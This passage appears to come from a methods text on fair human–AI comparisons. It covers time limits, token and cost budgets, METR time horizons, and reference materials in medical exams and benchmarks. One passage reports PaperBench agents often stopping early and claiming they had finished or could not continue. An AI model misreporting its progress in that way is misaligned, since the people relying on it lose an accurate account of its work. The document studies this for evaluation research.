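In vision research, the steep rise in scores with added time can take less than a second. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs of household objects for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaced each photograph to interrupt further processing. Participants had unlimited time to choose the object's name from a list of 50. The researchers collected 200,382 judgements of 4,771 photographs, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and randomised which photographs each person saw at each viewing time.

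They used the results to measure each picture's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest time at which at least half of the participants recognised the object. Easy pictures tended to be typical examples of their class, and hard ones were more likely to have poor lighting or something blocking the view. By this measure, almost 90% of the score on two well-known collections, ImageNet and ObjectNet, came from easy pictures.

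The models' accuracy fell on the hard pictures, but people in the laboratory still recognised nearly all of them when they had enough time. Researchers who allowed only 100 milliseconds would have missed this human advantage, because most people can't recognise the hard pictures that fast. They could easily have concluded that these pictures are about equally hard for people and models.

Mayo and colleagues also found that the same nominal time limit can produce quite different human baselines in the laboratory and online. They repeated the experiment in the laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the pictures and a fast monitor that they had checked with recordings at 200 frames per second. At 17 milliseconds, the laboratory participants were only about half as accurate as the online participants, probably because many home monitors are slow and kept the picture visible for about twice as long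 as intended. At 10 seconds, accuracy was nearly 100% in the laboratory and about 10 percentage points lower online, where people were probably more distracted.

The experiment also shows why researchers can't find the trade-off by comparing people's fast answers with their slow ones. Participants could take as long as they liked to choose a name, and their quick choices tended to be more accurate because people answer quickly when they have recognised the object and hesitate when they haven't. To measure how time affects accuracy, researchers have to set the time themselves, as Mayo and colleagues did with the viewing times.

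Experimenters can also set a short limit on purpose. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, the study from the previous section in which small changes to pictures led both networks and people to mistake a cat for a dog. They showed each picture to 38 people for only 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. The participants then had a little over two seconds to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

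The researchers kept the views this brief for two reasons. With more time, people would have got almost every unaltered picture right, and a small effect would have been hard to detect among near-perfect scores. Brief viewing also makes people rely more on the early stages of vision, as the previous section explained.

Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. The changes might have just made the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also added the same changes upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 were less accurate when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down, and the difference in average accuracy across all the trials was highly significant. The changes therefore affected people partly through their content.

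The result is good evidence that people and networks share some weaknesses in the first moments of seeing, but not that the pictures fool people in general. Elsayed and colleagues chose changes small enough that people without a time limit would usually still answer correctly, and their paper's title includes the words "Time-Limited Humans". Their direct comparison of short and long viewing was much weaker than the main experiment, because the long-viewing side was an email survey of 13 people about a single picture of a spider.

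### CAMELYON16: two hours or thirty

Time limits matter more when a comparison concerns a skilled profession. A well-known example is CAMELYON16, a competition that ran from November 2015 to November 2016. Research teams submitted programs to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes (metastases) in digital images of tissue slides. Of the 129 slides in the test set, 49 contained metastases. The organisers gave the same test set to pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue.

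They compared all readers, human and machine, by the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots cancers found against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reader has an AUC of 1, and one who rates slides at random has an AUC of 0.5. Two other useful measures are sensitivity, the share of cancerous slides that a reader identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy slides that a reader passes as healthy.

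| Reader | Time for 129 slides | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists (average) | 2 hours (median) | 0.810 | 62.8% | 98.5% |
| One pathologist without a limit | About 30 hours | 0.966 | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Best algorithm | Not recorded | 0.994 | Depends on the threshold chosen | Depends on the threshold chosen |

The 11 pathologists had a soft limit of two hours. The organisers let everyone finish without penalty, and the pathologists took between 72 and 180 minutes. The median time works out to about 56 seconds per slide, compared with an average of about 14 minutes per slide for the pathologist who had no limit.

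The best algorithm beat all 11 pathologists on the panel, whose individual AUCs ranged from 0.738 to 0.884. Its lead over the pathologist who had no time limit was much smaller. The 95% confidence interval for that pathologist's AUC was 0.927 to 0.998, which includes the algorithm's score, and the organisers described the two as comparable. Of the 32 algorithms, 15 had a higher AUC than the panel's average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, but only two had a higher AUC than the pathologist without a limit.

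The panel's mistakes fit the idea that the pathologists lacked time to search. They found 92.9% of the slides with a metastasis at least 2 millimetres across, but only 38.3% of the slides with only smaller ones. Even the best pathologist on the panel missed 37.1% of these. The panel rarely called a healthy slide cancerous, and was about as accurate on healthy slides as the pathologist who had 30 hours. Someone who has to scan a whole slide in under a minute would probably notice large metastases but overlook small ones. However, small metastases are hard to find at any speed, so the pattern doesn't prove that lack of time caused the mistakes.

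The difference in AUC between the panel and the pathologist without a limit is 0.156, which is about 85% of the algorithm's lead over the panel. It would be wrong to attribute all of that to time, because other things differed as well:

- **The people.** The 30-hour reading came from a single pathologist with more than ten years of experience, who may simply have been better than the others. The panel included a trainee, and only three of its members had a special interest in breast pathology.
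- **The slides.** The panel looked at glass slides through a microscope. The other pathologist looked at digital images on a screen, at high magnification, and had worked with such images for more than two years.
- **The task.** The panel only had to rate each slide. The pathologist without a limit also had to mark every metastasis, which forces a thorough search.

A cleaner experiment would have had the same pathologists read all the slides in the same format, with each slide randomly assigned to be read quickly or slowly.

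The difference in rating scales may also have helped the algorithms. Pathologists rated each slide on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor", while an algorithm could give any number from 0 to 1. If a reader says only yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which for the panel would be 0.807. The panel's actual average AUC was 0.810, so the extra steps added very little to the pathologists' score. An algorithm's AUC can rise when it rates a slide with cancer slightly above most healthy slides, even if it would not have called that slide cancer. The difference in scales can't explain why the pathologist with 30 hours did so much better than the panel, because that pathologist used the same five steps.

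The organisers had a good reason for the two-hour limit. They wanted to measure accuracy under the conditions of routine diagnosis, and they argued that an untimed reading would not measure this fairly, since no hospital could spend 30 hours on 129 slides. They chose two hours after trials with four other pathologists.

The organisers reproduced the pace of hospital pathology better than its other conditions. In a hospital, pathologists examine several sections of each lymph node and can order a special stain that makes tumour cells easier to see. In the Netherlands, where the panel worked, this stain was mandatory for slides that looked healthy. A pathologist who expects a second check can reasonably go through the first slide quickly, but the competition had no second check. The organisers acknowledged this difference. They also acknowledged that two hours doesn't represent the pace of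 work everywhere and that pathologists might be more accurate with more time.

The two-hour result therefore supports a claim about a pathologist's first look at routine speed. The 30-hour reading, though it comes from one person, is the better comparison for the claim that an algorithm can see signs of cancer that a pathologist can't. Even without a time limit, the pathologist missed three of the 49 cancerous slides and 27.6% of the individual metastases. The organisers could identify these misses because they had used the special stain to establish the correct answers for all but the obvious cases.

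### Thirty seconds a slide

A later study set a stricter limit for a different reason. Iizuka, Kanavati and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Models for Histopathological Classification of Gastric and Colonic Epithelial Tumours*, trained a model to classify images of stomach tissue as cancer, adenoma (a benign tumour) or tissue without a tumour. They then gave 23 pathologists and 15 medical students 30 seconds per image to classify 45 images, 15 of each kind. The pathologists got 85.9% right on average and the model 95.6%, a difference of four or five images.

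The researchers chose a short limit because the model took between 5 and 30 seconds per image and they saw its speed as its main advantage. The same treatment was questioned in the previous section for the one-second limit, though 30 seconds is at least long enough for a pathologist to do far better than guess. The researchers called the condition unrealistic for clinical practice and said that pathologists with enough time and resources would reach 100%.

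They did not test that prediction, and no group in the study worked without a limit, so we cannot know how many of the pathologists' mistakes came from hurrying. The pathologist in CAMELYON16 missed some cancers even with 30 hours, which is a reason for doubt, although finding tiny metastases in a lymph node is a different task from classifying a stomach tumour.

The medical students scored 41.2%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. More time would probably have helped them much less than it would have helped the pathologists, because the students may not have known what to look for.

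Iizuka and colleagues suggest using the model as soon as a slide has been scanned, so that pathologists see the most urgent cases first. Speed is an advantage in that role. But the pathologist who then examines the slide would not have to decide in 30 seconds, so the 85.9% is a poor estimate of how accurate the final diagnosis would be.

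## Comparing human time with model time

When people get an hour for a test, the researcher also has to decide how much time the model gets. An hour on the clock is the obvious answer, but what a model gets done in an hour depends on the speed of the computers it runs on, and a researcher can run ten copies of it at once. There are four budgets that a researcher could try to make equal:

- **Clock time** runs from the moment the test-taker receives the task until the answer is in. For a model, it depends partly on the provider's hardware and on how busy the servers are.
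- **Tokens** are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, such as a short word or part of a longer one. A token limit caps how much reasoning the model can write out, however fast it runs.
- **Steps** are separate actions, such as opening a file, running a program or filling in a form.
- **Money** covers the fee for using the model and the pay for the person's time.

Clock time and money mean the same thing for humans and models. Steps are only roughly comparable, because a model can write a whole program in one step while a person types and tests it bit by bit. Tokens have no real human equivalent, since most of what people think never becomes words.

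### One task, four verdicts

Suppose a bookkeeper and a model separately search a firm's accounts for 40 planted errors. The bookkeeper works for an hour, takes 60 steps, costs $45 and finds 24 errors. The researcher converts that hour into tokens by imagining the bookkeeper thinking aloud at 150 words a minute, which comes to 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. Each of the model's steps takes 12 seconds, uses 1,000 tokens and costs 5 cents.

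| Budget made equal | What the model can do with it | Errors the model finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 tokens | 12 steps in about 2 minutes, for $0.60 | 5 | Model 19 behind |
| 60 steps | 60 steps in 12 minutes, for $3 | 18 | Model 6 behind |
| One hour | 300 steps in an hour, for $15 | 24 | Tie |
| $45 | 900 steps in three hours, for $45 | 28 | Model 4 ahead |

Every row matches one budget and leaves the other three unequal. At equal cost, for example, the model takes three times as long as the bookkeeper and uses 15 times as many steps. The result can also change without any change to the model. If the provider doubled the speed of its servers, the model could take 600 steps in the hour and would probably win at equal clock time too. If the provider doubled its prices, the model's lead at equal cost would shrink.

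METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, doesn't publish exact completion times for models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times vary too much with the provider and the software around the model.

A firm that has to file its accounts tonight should compare people and models on clock time, and a firm deciding how to spend its budget should compare them on cost. The number of steps matters most when each step uses up something scarce, such as laboratory materials. Token limits are more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

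### How the lead can change hands

After choosing a budget, a researcher has to decide how large to make it, and the size can determine who wins. Suppose a model can reach at most 25% on a long project and gets most of the way there in the first hour. A person scores nothing for two hours while reading the material, then climbs slowly towards 50%. Using the speed–accuracy formula from the previous section, with no marks for guessing and a k of half an hour for the model and 15 hours for the person, the model leads by 22% to 0% after one hour. Because the person's maximum score is higher, they draw level after about 12 hours 24 minutes and lead by 48% to 25% after 48 hours.

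METR's RE-Bench showed such a reversal in 2024. Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Each person worked for at most eight hours, so the 32-hour result combines several attempts and doesn't show what one person could do in that time.

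OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on longer projects. It asked agents to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code, and gave partial credit for each requirement a submission met. Eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the 20 papers as a human baseline. OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

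Hours were counted somewhat differently for the people and the model. The people worked part-time over as much as four weeks and recorded their hours on a timesheet, including any time their machine spent running experiments overnight. They could also have thought about the problem between sessions without recording it. o1 worked continuously for up to 36 hours, and its clock stopped while it waited to retry a request the provider had rejected. The scoring favours the people, because the human score was the best of three attempts while o1's results were averages.

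The experiments also showed that a model may not use all the time it has. In the main test of all 20 papers, agents had up to 12 hours, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or couldn't continue. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop early and prompted the agents to work in small steps. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Tripling o1's limit to 36 hours raised its score only to 26.0%. So o1's main problem was poor use of its time, and a longer limit alone would have done little to close the gap with people.

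Matching humans and o1 on cost would have changed the comparison again. A 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost about $400. At the $100 an hour the researchers assumed for expert graders, 48 hours of human work would cost $4,800. That is enough for about 12 runs of o1, and a researcher could have kept the best one.

### What later models did

Both reversals involved models that are now old. METR still uses five of the seven RE-Bench problems, and counts an attempt as successful if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In a March post, METR (2026) compared two Anthropic models on these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time on one problem, but in only 0% to 50% of attempts on the other four. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on those four. The narrow lead that people had at eight hours in 2024 has therefore disappeared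 on most or all of these problems.

The solutions to these problems are public, so a model could have seen them in training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also noticed that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at problems like these, where the aim is to improve a measurable result. The new figures use only the eight-hour human standard, so they don't show whether people would still be ahead with 32 hours.

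*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested agents on a lighter version of PaperBench and stopped them after one hour to save money, because the agents in the original PaperBench tests had improved little after the first hour. This limit is reasonable for agents that behave like o1. But a newer model that kept improving for ten hours would lose most of its advantage, and readers couldn't see the loss in the published score. An evaluator could check for this by running a few tasks for longer.

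### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

METR also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the longer tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody had succeeded at a task, they estimated the time.

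Models then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's human time and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the human time for tasks it completes half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task that takes people 30 minutes, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

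A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. People and models don't need equal time here, because the human time only describes the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. METR limits the tokens and time a model can use, and checks afterwards whether it had enough tokens.

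In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. These figures depend on the human times used to calculate them, which can be too long or too short.

### What happens when only successes count

METR's calculation leaves out people who failed. On the longer software tasks, it used only the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. Suppose five people would need 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 hours to finish a task, but all have to stop after eight. Only the three fastest finish, and their geometric mean is 3.1 hours. Without the limit, the mean for all five would be 5.2 hours. A model that succeeds on such tasks half the time would get a horizon of about 3.1 hours when it should be 5.2.

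Leaving out failures therefore tends to make models look worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be strongest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeeded. If so, they may have underestimated how fast models are improving, because newer models get more of their credit from long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a similar argument and adds that the published horizons in effect compare models with METR's best engineers on each task, since the average engineer would have taken longer.

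*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that METR's recorded human times are probably too short for hard tasks, because people could drop tasks that weren't going well and most had to stop at around eight hours. The contributor trusts the estimated times even less. Nobody in METR's study had completed the contributor's own task, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by one person who had tried it out beforehand.

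However, counting every failure as a long attempt could be misleading, because some people lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted. The pay also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a better-paid task. When someone quits after 20 minutes for that reason, the researcher learns very little about how long the task takes.

Kwa and colleagues showed how much this matters by calculating a time horizon for the people they tested. It was only around 1.5 hours, although the people could spend up to eight hours on a task. By that measure, o3 was already ahead of skilled professionals in 2025. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with a model's, because many of the failures resulted from how they paid people.

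Random variation in human times makes the best models' time horizons look longer than they are. Most tasks have only a few human times or none, and METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times will therefore include some that were done by an unusually slow person. A model that solves one of these appears to have solved a longer task than it really did. METR's rough correction would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

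The method of averaging also matters. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also lengthen them, but METR gave no figure for this. Since the random variation has the opposite effect, it's unclear whether the published horizons of the best models are too long or too short. The general trend is less affected, because even a twofold error is small when task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000.

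For short tasks, the measured human time also depends on when the clock starts. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. These tasks may therefore seem harder than they are. For tasks under a minute, METR started the timer only after people had read the general instructions.

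### When the task doesn't wait

The tasks so far stay the same while the test-taker thinks. In a live auction, a bidder who thinks for too long loses the item, however good the decision would have been. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested 12 models on 50 tasks of this kind, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. One web task is to win an auction without bidding more than $3,600, and one game task is to steer a moving snake to five apples. The researchers ran the tasks with three different clocks:

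- With the **wall clock**, the task continues for as long as the model really takes to respond.
- With the **paused clock**, the task freezes while the model thinks.
- With the **token clock**, the task moves forward by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, however fast its servers are.

These clocks can give very different times for the same move. In Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five pieces in a row, a player had 10 seconds per move. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking its coordinates and used 1,501 tokens on its first move, which took 12.5 seconds of real time and missed the deadline. The token clock would have counted about 23.5 seconds for the same thinking, and the paused clock would have counted none.

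The choice of clock greatly affected the results. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the paused clock, 30% with the token clock and 14% with the wall clock. With the paused clock, more reasoning helped all six models tested, but it could lower scores when time mattered. With the token clock, for example, Opus 5 completed 44% of the tasks on low effort and 30% on high.

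The researchers also varied the tokens per second for models on low effort, and the leader changed, as it had between people and agents on RE-Bench.

| Tokens per simulated second | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 26% | 22% |
| 64 | 34% | 24% |
| 128 | 32% | 58% |
| No time cost | 42% | 60% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 10 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 64 tokens per second and 26 points behind at 128. The 10-point lead is only five of the 50 tasks and could be luck, but the 26-point gap is 13 tasks. Testing at only one rate would not have shown that the ranking depended on the rate.

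For the human baseline, Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people on Prolific, and five different people attempted each task. Participants could read a task's instructions for as long as they liked before pressing Start, which revealed the task and started its clock. The instructions stayed on the screen beside the task. Participants used a mouse and keyboard while the task kept moving, so their results are comparable only with the models' wall-clock results.

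People succeeded in 7.3% of attempts at the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall. In games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. The researchers suggest that models take in detailed instructions faster, while people react faster to what they see. In games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

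Across all 50 tasks, these figures give overall success rates of about 33% for people and 43% for GPT-6 Astra. The model leads partly because there are more web tasks than games. With 20 web tasks and 30 games, the same success rates on each type would put people ahead, at about 46% compared with 38% for the model.

The 7.3% is surprising because the time people spent reading the instructions didn't count against them. Some may have hurried through the instructions anyway, or understood them fully only once they saw the page. Another likely cause is that the clock counted a model's thinking time but not the time the software took to carry out its clicks and typing. People had to move the mouse and type while the clock ran, which would particularly handicap them on web forms. Models also received a list of the elements they could use on each screen. But they saw only one image per second,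 while people saw continuous movement, which probably helped people in games.

The human result on web tasks therefore shows that people were often too slow under these rules. It doesn't show that they would do badly with more time, because the study had no human group with a paused or slower clock.

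## Reference materials and what a model has memorised

Extra time helps people more when they can use it to look something up, as the bookkeepers could with the tax handbook. A closed-book test allows no reference materials, while an open-book test may allow anything from one textbook to the whole web. When a person takes the test, it's easy to tell which kind it is by checking whether the handbook is on the desk. A model may have processed the same handbook during training, so it's less obvious that a test without the handbook is closed-book for the model.

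### What training leaves in a model

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) introduced the term "closed-book question answering" for language models. The researchers gave models of up to 11 billion parameters questions without any accompanying documents, so the models had to rely on information stored in their parameters. "Closed-book" describes only the prompt, so the training data could still include the textbook behind the questions.

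Those stored facts account for nearly all of a model's score on simple factual questions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text so that they could learn the language without the facts. One of these models, with about three billion parameters, scored 3.8% on a set of factual questions called LAMA, while the same kind of model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3%.

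But training on a passage doesn't give a model the same access to it as having it in the prompt. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this with small models called nanochat, whose training text is known. Without documents in the prompt, the models did better on questions whose answers appeared in that text, and larger models did better than smaller ones. All the models improved greatly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their own training data. The relative gain was smaller for the larger models, which had memorised more.

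Training on a passage also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, an early language model, had trouble remembering details and answering questions about the ones it did remember.

### The memorisation argument

Someone who thinks that people deserve reference materials in a comparison with a model can argue as follows:

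1. The model's training data included the reference works that answer the test questions.
2. The model can use the contents of those works during the test, even without web search.
3. People can use the same contents only if they have the works in front of them.
4. A fair comparison gives both sides the use of the same information.

If all four premises are true, people should have the reference works even when the model has no search tool.

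The first premise is probably true of well-known textbooks, but outsiders usually can't check it because few developers publish their training data. The second is only partly true, since a familiar passage still helped the nanochat models.

The third premise leaves out that people have studied too. A doctor in a closed-book exam remembers some of what they read in medical textbooks and can't check the rest. The model is in roughly the same position, so a closed-book test for both could count as equivalent conditions. A defender of the argument could reply that the amounts are very different, since no doctor has read the textbooks of every specialty. But if the claim is about who knows more medicine, that breadth is part of what is being compared. If the claim is about one specialty, researchers can keep the test closed-book and ask each doctor questions from their own field, which removes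 most of the model's advantage in breadth.

The fourth premise is wrong when a test is meant to measure recall. A 2011 post on the medical blog KevinMD defended the closed-book exams of the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in the United States. It argued that the questions cover what a specialist should know without looking it up, and that doctors must remember enough to make sense of the aids they consult. A 2014 KevinMD post, by someone who looks things up or asks a colleague when unsure, argued that exams should instead test how well doctors find information. The disagreement dates back to at least 1934, when two researchers quoted in CertMag wrote that open-book exams offer "a more natural situation".

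Reference works also don't fully match a model's memory, because people need time to look things up, while a model recalls a stored fact as it writes its answer. *Answers to Questions Posed During Daily Patient Care* recorded the searches of hospital doctors in internal medicine between 2005 and 2007. Searches took 252 seconds on average, and the doctors found full answers to 53% of their questions. Search tools have probably become faster since then, but someone who needs four minutes to find an answer gains little from reference works when the test allows one minute per question.

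A separate problem arises if the model has memorised the test itself. *NanoKnow* tested models on questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts. The models did better when given the original text that went with the question than when given a passage from their training data that also contained the answer. The paper likened the training passage to a textbook and the original text to an answer booklet. Giving people a textbook might make up for what a model has learned about the field, but it can't make up for the model having learned the answer booklet, so the test would then need new questions.

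### Doctors and a model with the same drug information

Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested primary care physicians and AMIE, a Google medical research system built on its Gemini models, both with and without reference materials. The test, RxQA, has 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, which pharmacists divided into easier and harder questions. In the open-book condition, physicians received the relevant drug labels for each question, while AMIE could retrieve information from an American and a British drug reference.

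| Questions | References | Physicians | AMIE | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | None | 46.6% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
| Easier | Drug information | 67.4% | 73.8% | 6.4 points |
| Harder | None | 41.5% | 50.6% | 9.1 points |
| Harder | Drug information | 47.8% | 57.9% | 10.1 points |

AMIE's lead over physicians was about the same in closed-book and open-book tests, as long as both sides had the same condition, though it was statistically significant only on the harder questions. Unequal conditions would have greatly changed the result. On the easier questions, physicians with labels beat AMIE without references by 14.6 points, and AMIE with references beat physicians without labels by 27.2 points.

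If the memorisation argument is right, only the people should get references, as in the first of those unequal comparisons. But on the easier questions, AMIE gained 21.0 points from references and the physicians gained 20.8. If training had been as good as having the drug reference open, AMIE would have gained almost nothing. Some of the drug information may have been missing from its training data, but in that case the argument's first premise is false.

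These gains are probably close to the most that references can add, because the researchers derived the questions from the same two drug references and the physicians didn't have to search for the right label. Even so, the physicians gained only 6.3 points on the harder questions.

### How much references add for the same kind of candidate

Professional exams are more typical, because candidates have to find the right page themselves within the time limit. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, ran a trial for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) in which 825 physicians took the same version of its recertification exam. The researchers randomly assigned them to take it closed-book or with UpToDate, an online medical reference, and with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes.

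Physicians with UpToDate spent 110.3 seconds per question, compared with 79.2 seconds for those without it. They consulted it on 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *'Open-book' format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), and only 54% of the physicians who answered a survey afterwards said they had enough time to look things up. ABIM (2017) expected little effect on the pass rate, but marks could still rise among physicians who would have passed anyway.

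The open-book exam was also slightly better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Kuehn (2017) reported for Medscape that the more skilled physicians seemed to benefit more from the reference. This is probably because they knew what to look up and could recognise the answer. If so, references could matter more for an expert baseline than the average result suggests. But the exam didn't count towards certification, so some physicians may not have tried as hard as they would in a real one.

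*Randomised controlled trial of students access to resources in an examination* (2021) compared medical students' scores on multiple-choice exams taken with and without resources, in an order assigned at random. Students needed more time with resources, but their scores were no different. A panel of examiners had expected resources to help and set the pass mark at 59% for the open-book exam and 47% for the closed-book one. As a result, 71% of students passed closed-book and only 34% passed open-book. A researcher who raised a closed-book human baseline by a guessed amount, to allow for missing references, could likewise overestimate how much references help.

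*The effect of access to electronic resources during examination* (Al-Sharbatti, Hamdy and colleagues, 2022) found a small gain in scores among 390 medical and dental students, who each took the first part of an exam without electronic resources and the second part with them. The published overall averages are 57.7 without resources and 63.3 with them, but the second figure doesn't match the results for the five separate courses. Weighted by the number of students, the course results average about 60.9, a gain of roughly 3 points. The two parts had different questions of similar measured difficulty.

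The gains came from questions that asked students to recall or understand facts. In the respiratory system course, for example, scores on these questions rose from 50.4 to 68.6, while scores on questions that required applying knowledge went from 49.6 to 51.1. The type of question may therefore matter more than the reference. Giving people a textbook could change the baseline a lot on a benchmark full of isolated facts, but might not change it at all on a benchmark of long clinical puzzles.

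Two other studies found larger effects, but they compared separate groups of people. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification Examination* covered 546 physicians in one medical subspecialty. After adjustment for their scores on their first certification exam, physicians with references averaged 534 on the exam's scale and those without averaged 473. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, enough to move an average physician past about three-quarters of their peers. Unlike random assignment, the adjustment can't correct for every difference between the groups. Physicians with references were also about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left, so more time might have increased the gain.

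Imperial College London made its closed-book exam for second-year medical students open-book because of the pandemic. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average score rose from 72.1% in 2019 to 85.7% in 2020. The two exams shared only 16 of their 128 multiple-choice questions, and the 2020 students sat theirs remotely, where nobody could watch for cheating. Easier questions or help from friends may explain some of the 13.6-point rise. When the same medical school moved its final-year exam online, the median mark stayed the same.

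People may also prepare differently if they know they will have references. In *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, students who took open-book practice tests later got 48% on related exam questions, compared with 61% for students who took closed-book ones. This matters less for most human baselines, whose participants don't study for the test, than for exams that people prepare for over several weeks.

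| Study | Who took each version | What else differed | Result with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipner and colleagues | Physicians assigned at random | Nothing apart from the extra time, which the trial varied separately | Little effect expected on the pass rate |
| *Randomised controlled trial of students access to resources in an examination* | The same students, in random order | Nothing by design | No difference in scores |
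| Al-Sharbatti and colleagues | The same students | The questions, and the open-book part came second | About 3 points higher |
| Liévin and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Physicians received the right drug label | 6 to 21 points higher |
| *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification Examination* | Different physicians, adjusted for earlier scores | Possibly motivation, preparation and year of exam | 62 points higher on the exam's own scale |
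| Davies and colleagues | Different year groups | Most questions, the place and supervision | 13.6 points higher |

The first two studies best isolate the effect of having references. Together with the third, they suggest that references add between zero and a few percentage points to scores on a mixed exam with a minute or two per question. Results on Al-Sharbatti and colleagues' recall questions and the easier RxQA questions suggest that the gain can approach 20 points when the answer is a fact that people can find quickly. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and earlier reviews that covered more subjects disagree about whether open-book exams raise scores.

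### What people could consult in four benchmarks

AI benchmarks that report human scores have had quite different rules on the use of references. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34% with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for errors they identified afterwards.

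The 31-point difference is between different people, so it reflects expertise much more than the value of web access. To measure the value of web access, researchers would need to test the same people with and without it. Still, the web can't have helped the non-experts much. Guessing gives 25%, so if they would have scored at least that well without the web, half an hour online added at most 9 points.

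This result also weakens the idea that a model with a high closed-book score is only recalling memorised text. The non-experts could search far more text than any model can recall word for word, and still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. The model may still have memorised the answers themselves, since GPQA has been public for years.

Developers often report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The 34% and 65% are for the full set and don't apply to Diamond. Recalculating them for Diamond from the same people's answers wouldn't help, because the selection guarantees a perfect score for the experts and a low one for the non-experts.

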